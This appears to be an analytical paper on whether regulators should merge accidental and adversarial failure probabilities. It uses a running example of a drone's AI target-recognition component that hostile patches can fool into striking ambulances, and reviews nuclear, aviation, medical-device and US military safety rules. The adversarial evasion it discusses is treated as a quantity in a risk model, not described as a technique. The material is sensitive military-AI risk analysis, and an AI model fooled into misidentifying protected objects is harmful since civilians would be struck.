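In July the NRC proposed revising many of the regulations around the aircraft rule in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The summary of the proposal's main provisions does not mention the aircraft rule itself, but the proposal would change the siting rules that the NRC cited as continuing protection against aircraft accidents. It would also introduce "data-backed thresholds" for deciding which events a reactor's designers must consider. Data can support a threshold for accidental crashes, but there is no comparable record of airliners deliberately flown into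 reactors, so an attack would need either a separate rule or a probability based on judgement. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expects the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Part 53, which applicants can choose to use, also gives probability a larger role by making probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning as well as to safety (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). This does not necessarily lead to a single risk figure, because an engineer can, without assigning a probability to an attack, use such an assessment to find which pumps matter most if attackers damage a plant.

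Also in June, the NRC proposed changes to its security regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that these would let plant owners greatly weaken their defences against terrorists. If the group is right, other kinds of attack could become more likely to succeed just as the requirement to design for aircraft impacts expires.

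### Leaving an unquantified attack out of a review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of their decisions, although it does not tell them what to decide. Courts have considered whether a terrorist attack on a nuclear site counts as such an effect, and whether an agency can ignore an attack because nobody can calculate its probability.

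In 2001 the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California applied to store used fuel there in steel canisters inside concrete casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the Sierra Club asked the NRC to consider the environmental effects of an attack. The NRC refused. Judge Thomas (2006), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, lists its four reasons:

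1. An attack is too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence.
2. Nobody can determine the risk of an attack, so an analysis would probably be meaningless.
3. NEPA does not require a "worst-case" analysis.
4. A public process is the wrong place to discuss sensitive security information.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that the NRC had failed to comply with NEPA, but it rejected the groups' claims under two other laws. Any one of the four reasons would have been enough for the NRC to win on NEPA, so the court must have found all of them insufficient, including the lack of a probability.

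That reason was weak in any case, because the NRC was already studying how well fuel storage sites would withstand various terrorist acts, and planned to use the results to decide whether to change its security rules. It evidently expected to learn something useful without an attack probability. Under its second and third reasons together, an agency could do very little about terrorism. It could not calculate an expected loss without a probability, and it could leave out the consequences if it did not have to assume an attack. The objection about secrecy is stronger, but an agency could keep the details confidential and publish its general conclusions.

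The NRC took the same position the following year, when New Jersey asked it to study an aircraft attack before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor. This time it won in the Third Circuit, where Judge Roth (2009) wrote for the court in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision, and that an attack on Oyster Creek had no such relationship to the renewal. The NRC had argued that the level of risk depends on political, social and economic factors outside the licensing process.

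This argument would be less convincing for the drone. A patch designed to make a drone strike an ambulance is useless until somebody deploys the drone, so accepting the drone is a direct cause of the opportunity to attack. Renewing a reactor's licence also keeps a potential target in operation, but used fuel would remain on the site for some time even if the reactor closed.

The Third Circuit also relied on the NRC's earlier conclusion that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident, against which New Jersey had offered no evidence. This comparison limits the damage but not the risk. Suppose a severe accident has an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 and an attack causing the same release has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Counting attacks would make the total risk about 11 times as high, although no single release would be any worse. The NRC also judged that the risk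 of sabotage was small, while accepting that nobody could quantify the threat accurately. These claims are compatible, because someone can have good reason to think that a probability is low without knowing its value, but the comparison with accidents does not supply that reason.

The NRC may soon narrow its environmental reviews. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) describes a July proposal to exclude effects that result from a long causal chain or that the agency cannot prevent. Fourteen states and a Texas county objected in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) that the proposed definition of "effects" conflicts with NEPA. The definition covers effects connected to radiological safety or national defence, which could include those of an attack on a reactor. But the NRC could still argue, as it did about Oyster Creek, that an attack involves too long a causal chain, so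 the proposal does not clearly settle the disagreement between the courts.

### Warheads, airliners and medical devices

US safety criteria for nuclear warheads, adopted by the Defense Department in 1968, limit the probability of an unintended nuclear detonation before a warhead receives the signals that arm it. The limit is one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a plane crash. Later directives on nuclear weapon safety have kept the same numbers. Separate requirements for security and control of use cover attempts to detonate a warhead without permission.

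The limit for accidents has the same form as *w*, because it applies given that something has gone wrong, but a fire does not look for the weakest point in a warhead. The two limits also have different units, a lifetime and an accident. An analyst who knows how often accidents happen can still combine them. If a warhead has on average *q* accidents in its lifetime, and *q* is small, the total probability of an unintended detonation is at most about

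$$10^{-9} + q \times 10^{-6}.$$

If one warhead in 1,000 has an accident, normal conditions and accidents each contribute one in a billion to the total risk. If one in 100 does, accidents contribute ten times as much as normal conditions. The separate limits let engineers certify a warhead without knowing the chance of an accident, but anyone with an estimate of that chance can still calculate the total.

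For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which it interprets in guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. It also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause such a disaster, so it uses more than one criterion even for accidents alone. For cyberattacks, applicants must identify ways in which someone could deliberately interfere with the aircraft's electronics, assess the effects on safety and protect against them, but they do not have to meet a numerical limit on the probability of an attack. The FAA long imposed such requirements on individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule. The European Union's regulator has had one since 2021.

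Manufacturers of medical devices usually rate a hazard by the probability and severity of the harm. In 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that the probability of a cyberattack is very hard to estimate. It accepted that manufacturers could set the probability to 1, but suggested they instead rate how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. A weakness in a pacemaker, for example, might be harder to exploit if the attacker has to stand near the patient or needs a password. In its guidance for new devices, reissued in June 2025, the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess exploitability rather than probability.

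An exploitability rating is harder to combine with a failure rate than either warhead limit is. A rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of harm, or necessarily twice the danger of a 4. The rating also mixes a property of the device with a guess about attackers, since an easy attack is more likely to succeed and probably more likely to be tried. It can help a manufacturer decide which weakness to fix first, but the drone official could not get *w* or *p* from it.

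### Why separate rules do not prove separate scales

These examples are good evidence that regulators can make decisions, including whether to accept a system, without a merged figure. The warhead limits have been in use for more than half a century, and the NRC applied its aircraft rule to new reactor designs without agreeing on an attack probability.

Regulators' separate treatment of accidental and deliberate failures is weaker evidence for the strong claim that the two share no scale. Regulators have more ordinary reasons to separate them, because they have records of accidents but few of attacks, they want to keep security evidence secret, and different laws often govern the two. The FDA said it avoided probability because probability is difficult to estimate, which suggests that the agency considered it meaningful. The NRC compared releases from sabotage directly with releases from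 accidents when it defended its decision on Oyster Creek.

The long use of separate rules also does not show that they lead to the best decisions. A regulator that accepts system X and rejects system Y, as in the earlier example, may never find out that Y would have caused fewer failures, because nobody uses Y. Serious attacks on reactors and airliners' electronics are too rare for anyone to tell whether using a merged figure would have led to better results.

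## What a military acceptance decision would have to state

Attacks on reactors are rare, but a drone in a war could meet hostile patches every day. The official who accepts the drone must also follow the military's rules, and American rules differ on whether accidents and attacks should be combined in one figure.

### A severity and a probability for each hazard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the basic US rules on accidental harm. Engineers list a system's hazards and give each one a severity category and a probability level. A hazard that could kill somebody is "catastrophic", the worst of four severities. A matrix converts each pair into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. An official with the right authority must accept the risk before the military exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must agree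 if the level is high or serious.

An appendix suggests numerical bands for the probability levels. The table applies them to the running example, counting a strike on an ambulance as catastrophic.

| Attack probability *p* | Merged figure | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High |
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | Occasional | High |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High |
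| 0.8 | 0.24 | Frequent (0.1 or more) | High |

An official who saw only the risk level couldn't tell whether the adversary never attacks or attacks in four of every five engagements. For this component, merging the two figures matters only at the very edge of a band. The exact bound from 3,000 clean trials is 0.000998, which counts as "remote" and makes the risk serious instead of high. With 2,994 clean trials, the risk would have been high. If the official includes attacks, the risk becomes high once the adversary attacks in more than about one in 156,000 engagements.

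The boundaries are set partly by convention. A 2005 presentation published by the defence industry association NDIA explains that a committee chose them. The one-in-a-million limit for "improbable" came from munitions work, where it had seemed impossible to approach.

The bands also need a unit. The Department of Defense allows several, including missile firings, flight hours and the life of one item, and each programme has to document its choice. Suppose one drone meets 50 protected objects in its life. Without attacks, its chance of at least one failure is about 5%, which falls in the "probable" band. At a merged figure of 0.0040, the chance rises to about 18%, which is "frequent".

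Whether a programme should count attacks depends on how it reads the definition of a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. If a patch makes the drone strike an ambulance, the adversary intended the deaths but the military did not. The foreword to the standard refers to accidental harm, which suggests leaving attacks out. If attacks do count, a patch is one more cause of a known hazard. The probability level then has to cover every cause, and the programme needs the merged figure.

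For software, the standard does not rely on probability alone, because the failure probability of a single function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. Engineers instead combine severity with the amount of control the software has. If the drone can fire without anyone being able to intervene, its recognition software falls into the most demanding of five classes. The programme must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it leaves any of this work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

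An optional appendix rates a software defect by the number of independent safeguards left between it and a catastrophe. The risk is high if none are left and low if three are. The rating assumes that the defect has occurred, much as *w* assumes an attack. But an adversary may be able to defeat several safeguards at once. For example, an operator who confirms each target counts as a safeguard but might trust the drone's label. The standard therefore requires neither a combined figure nor separate values of *r* and *w* for recognition software.

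These definitions and tables come from the 2012 text. A catalogue entry for the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) describes a later revision, Change 1, as the most current, and a May 2026 Air Force supplement for one of its test complexes still uses it. Slides from a 2024 NDIA conference report 62 gaps in the standard and describe a possible new edition, MIL-STD-882F.

### Separate findings from operational tests

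Operational testers find out whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets their rules for weapons that use AI, including image recognition but not generative AI or reinforcement learning. Testers evaluate, roughly, whether the system accomplishes its mission (effectiveness), whether troops can operate and maintain it (suitability), whether it withstands the enemy (survivability) and, where relevant, whether it does the intended damage (lethality).

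Tests of survivability and lethality must include evasion, which means deliberately deceiving an AI system, for example with a hostile patch. These tests could therefore provide evidence about *w*, while tests of effectiveness would provide most of the evidence about *r*. This is close to having separate criteria, but the findings do not divide fully into accidents and attacks, because testers must also consider survivability when they judge effectiveness and suitability. Testers should quantify risks "where possible", but the manual gives no attack probability and no formula for adding the findings together.

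One requirement for test data could mislead an official who copies an error rate from a test report. The testers' independent data set, which the developers never see, must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. Suppose unfamiliar scenes make up a third of the test set but only 3% of real engagements, and the component fails on 1% of them and on 0.05% of the rest. The error rate on the test set is then 0.0037, while *r* is 0.0008. An official who compared the test-set rate with a threshold of 0.001 would reject a component whose *r* meets that threshold.

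Even accurate values of *r* and *w* describe only the component. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. An operator might catch many of the component's errors, or poor images from the drone might make those errors more common.

The manual belongs to a recent set of operational-test rules, which override conflicting passages on operational testing in an older instruction, 5000.89, according to DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). A Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) still lists the older instruction among its policies. Instructions and manuals set the requirements, while guidebooks such as that one and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) help engineers carry out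 tests (CSIAC, 2025). Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) reports a newer manual on cyber testing during development. An official could therefore receive evidence about attacks from several test programmes, each with its own list of attacks.

### One definition of failure for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, provides the strongest official support for treating the two kinds of failure alike. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an earlier edition counted jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, along with unanticipated battlefield situations. It defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damaged people or objects the human operators did not intend to target. This definition depends only on the operators' intentions, so an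 unintended strike on an ambulance counts whether fog or an adversarial patch caused it.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the aim of minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A supporter of the merged figure could fairly cite that aim. But the directive sets no numerical limit. It also requires weapons to work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, which is closer to a requirement on *w* than to one on the sum.

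As of March 2026, the directive's latest update dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, so an official who relies on the 2023 text needs to check whether it has been replaced.

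A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about an update that compressed testing. Among the questions his office published, he asked whether the department had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit autonomous-weapons incidents to undermine American basing and overflight rights. The adversary in the running example, who wants a mistaken strike for propaganda, has a similar motive.

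Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules implement a set of ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A British team therefore has to address both ordinary failures and attacks, but the principle does not specify how much increase in one risk is acceptable for a reduction in the other.

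### Attack probability in war

None of these documents supplies a value for *p*, and a value that is reasonable in peacetime may be far too low in a war. An enemy who controls a town and has a working patch could put a copy on every ambulance there. If *p* is 0.8, the merged figure is

$$0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.2402.$$

All but 0.0002 of this figure comes from attacks. An official who accepted the drone at *p* = 0.01 accepted a merged figure of 0.0040, about a sixtieth as large. Nuclear planners largely avoid this problem because damage expectancy assumes that a decision to launch has been made, but the official may have to accept the drone years before the fighting begins.

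A capable enemy might not attack that often. Mistaken strikes may lose their propaganda value once they become routine, and the military may withdraw the drone after the first few. Attacks may also be common in one sector and absent in the next, or begin only after the enemy has studied the drone for a month.

An average over time hides these differences, especially because the drone is busiest when attacks are most likely. For example, a fleet might spend 360 quiet days meeting one protected object a day, with *p* = 0.001, and then fight for five days, meeting 200 a day with *p* = 0.8. The average of *p* over the 365 days is about 0.012, which gives a merged figure of 0.0046 and about 6 expected failures in the 1,360 engagements. But nearly three-quarters of the engagements happen during the five days of fighting. The average of *p* over engagements is therefore 0.59, and the expected number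 of failures is about 240. With a threshold of 0.005, the official would accept the drone using the first average and reject it using the second.

War can change the other inputs too. Smoke and damaged vehicles may raise *r*. The stated attack set excludes attacks by anyone with a copy of the model, but an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may have one. If *p* is 0.8 and half of the attacks come from outside the set, the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.24 to 0.52.

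Troops may at least become able to measure *p* during the fighting by looking for patches. But they need to inspect a fair sample of the protected objects the drone has encountered. If they inspect only the ones it struck by mistake, they will greatly overestimate *p*. At *p* = 0.01, attacks account for about 75% of the failures, so investigators who found patches at three-quarters of the mistaken strikes might conclude that the enemy attacks three engagements in four, when it actually attacks one in 100.

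### Four acceptance statements

Suppose the official's threshold for total risk is 0.005 per engagement. With a single figure, the acceptance could read:

> The component labels a protected object as a target in at most 0.40% of engagements, assuming that the adversary attacks no more than one engagement in 100 and uses only the listed attacks. The limit is 0.5%.

The signatory accepts both the total and the intelligence officer's judgement about *p*. A briefing slide may give the 0.40% without that judgement, and a commander in another theatre may then read the figure as a property of the drone.

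An official who prefers separate thresholds would sign something like this:

> Without an attack, the component fails in at most 0.1% of engagements. Under any listed attack, it fails in at most 30%. The acceptance limits for these rates are 0.1% and 35%, respectively. This acceptance does not depend on how often attacks occur.

This statement stays true even if the enemy attacks 80% of engagements (*p* = 0.8). But the signatory has accepted failure in up to 30% of attacked engagements, however many there are, and a reader could assume that a component that meets both limits has a low total risk. Few officials would allow 35% if they expected attacks that often, so whoever set the limit probably assumed, without saying so, that attacks are rare. A component that only just met both limits would exceed a total risk of 0.005 once the enemy attacked more than one engagement in 87.

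A statement with a range makes the belief explicit:

> The component fails in at most 0.13% of engagements if the adversary attacks one in 1,000, rising to at most 0.40% if it attacks one in 100. The commander must suspend the component's use if attacks become more common than one engagement in 75, because the failure rate could then exceed the limit of 0.5%.

Here the signatory accepts the range and relies on the commander to notice when attacks pass the break-even value, which may take a long time. By the same calculation that gave the bound on *r*, troops would have to inspect about 220 randomly chosen engagements and find no patches before they could say with 95% confidence that attacks were rarer than one in 75. Even that result would apply only to the period they inspected, because the enemy could start using patches the next day.

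With a modelled attacker, the signatory accepts a theory about the enemy:

> The adversary has an opportunity to attack in 2% of engagements and believes that attacks succeed 30% of the time. A success is worth between zero and ten times the cost of an attempt, with every value equally likely. On these assumptions, the adversary attacks one engagement in 75, and the component fails in at most 0.499% of engagements.

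So much detail can make the assumptions look like military intelligence. The figure is also sensitive to those assumptions. If the enemy captures more territory and has an opportunity in 80% of engagements instead of 2%, the same model gives a failure rate of 16%.

The four statements also respond differently to news. The table shows whether each piece of new information, taken separately, would reopen the decision.

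| New information | Single figure | Separate thresholds | Range with *p\** | Modelled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise to one engagement in 50 | Reopens (0.0070) | Stands | Reopens (*p\** is 1 in 75) | Reopens (0.0070) |
| A new patch raises *w* to 0.40 | Just stands (0.00499) | Reopens | Just stands (*p\** falls to 1 in 100) | Reopens (0.0070) |
| Retraining raises *r* to 0.0015 | Stands (0.0045) | Reopens | Stands (*p\** falls to 1 in 85) | Reopens (0.0055) |
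| A success may be worth up to 20 times the cost of an attempt | Stands unless someone revises *p* | Stands | Stands unless someone revises the range | Reopens (0.0060) |

With the modelled attacker, every change reopens the decision, partly because the risk figure started so close to the limit. The separate thresholds have a more serious gap, since they register both changes to the component but neither change in the enemy's behaviour or motives. An official who uses them needs another way to find out that a war has changed the risk.

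Existing rules do not reliably fill this gap. Under MIL-STD-882E, the military must accept a risk again if mishap reports or other sources show that it is higher than before, but a programme that leaves attacks out of its risk figure would have no reason to revise it when attacks increase. The test manual is more explicit and requires programmes to plan to re-evaluate their measures as the threat changes. A recent rule for counter-drone weapons instead limits repeat reviews. According to an official announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will review a weapon's safety only once for each configuration and use, unless a material change has introduced a new risk. An enemy's new patch changes neither the weapon nor its use, so it would prompt another review only if someone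 still counted it as a material change.

### Accepting, choosing and authorising

An official who accepts a drone for years of service cannot know where it will fight, so the statement needs to stay accurate when *p* changes. This favours recording *r*, *w* and the stated attack set separately. If the statement also included the break-even value, later commanders could see when the total becomes unacceptable. A single figure is less suitable because nobody can revise it for a new theatre without recovering the inputs.

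A threshold is less useful to a programme choosing between designs, which has to combine the figures to find out which design fails less often at plausible values of *p*. The stronger hardening described earlier lowered *w* from 0.30 to 0.10 but doubled *r* to 0.002. It gives a lower merged figure than the original component whenever the adversary attacks in more than about one engagement in 200. At *p* = 0.8 it cuts the expected failures in 10,000 engagements from about 2,400 to about 800, while halving the original's *r* instead would prevent only one failure. Neither design comes close to a threshold of 0.005 at that *p*. A component with an *r* of 0.001 would need a *w* of 0.006 or less to meet it, a fiftieth of the original's.

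Authorising the drone for a particular operation is another decision. The commander may have recent intelligence about patches in one town and needs a value or range for *p* for only the next few days. MIL-STD-882E already allows several risk acceptances over a system's life, each tied to a particular configuration and event, but its typical events are tests, demonstrations and fielding, not combat operations.

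The commander also has to consider what the unit would do without the drone. Suppose the alternative is a crewed aircraft whose pilots mistake one protected object in 100 for a target and are not fooled by patches. If the aim is to minimise mistaken strikes, the commander should compare the drone with the aircraft's failure rate of 0.01 instead of the acceptance threshold of 0.005. The drone is then the better choice as long as

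$$p < \frac{0.01 - 0.001}{0.30 - 0.001} \approx 0.030,$$

or about one attacked engagement in 33. At one in 50, the drone would exceed its acceptance threshold and still hit fewer ambulances than the aircraft. A military that treats the threshold as an absolute duty would have to keep the drone on the ground anyway.

The commander can also change the risk by restricting how troops use the drone, for instance by banning it in fog or requiring an operator to check every target. MIL-STD-882E advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill someone. If the order to check targets is the only protection against patches, a tired operator who approves every label leaves *w* at 0.30.
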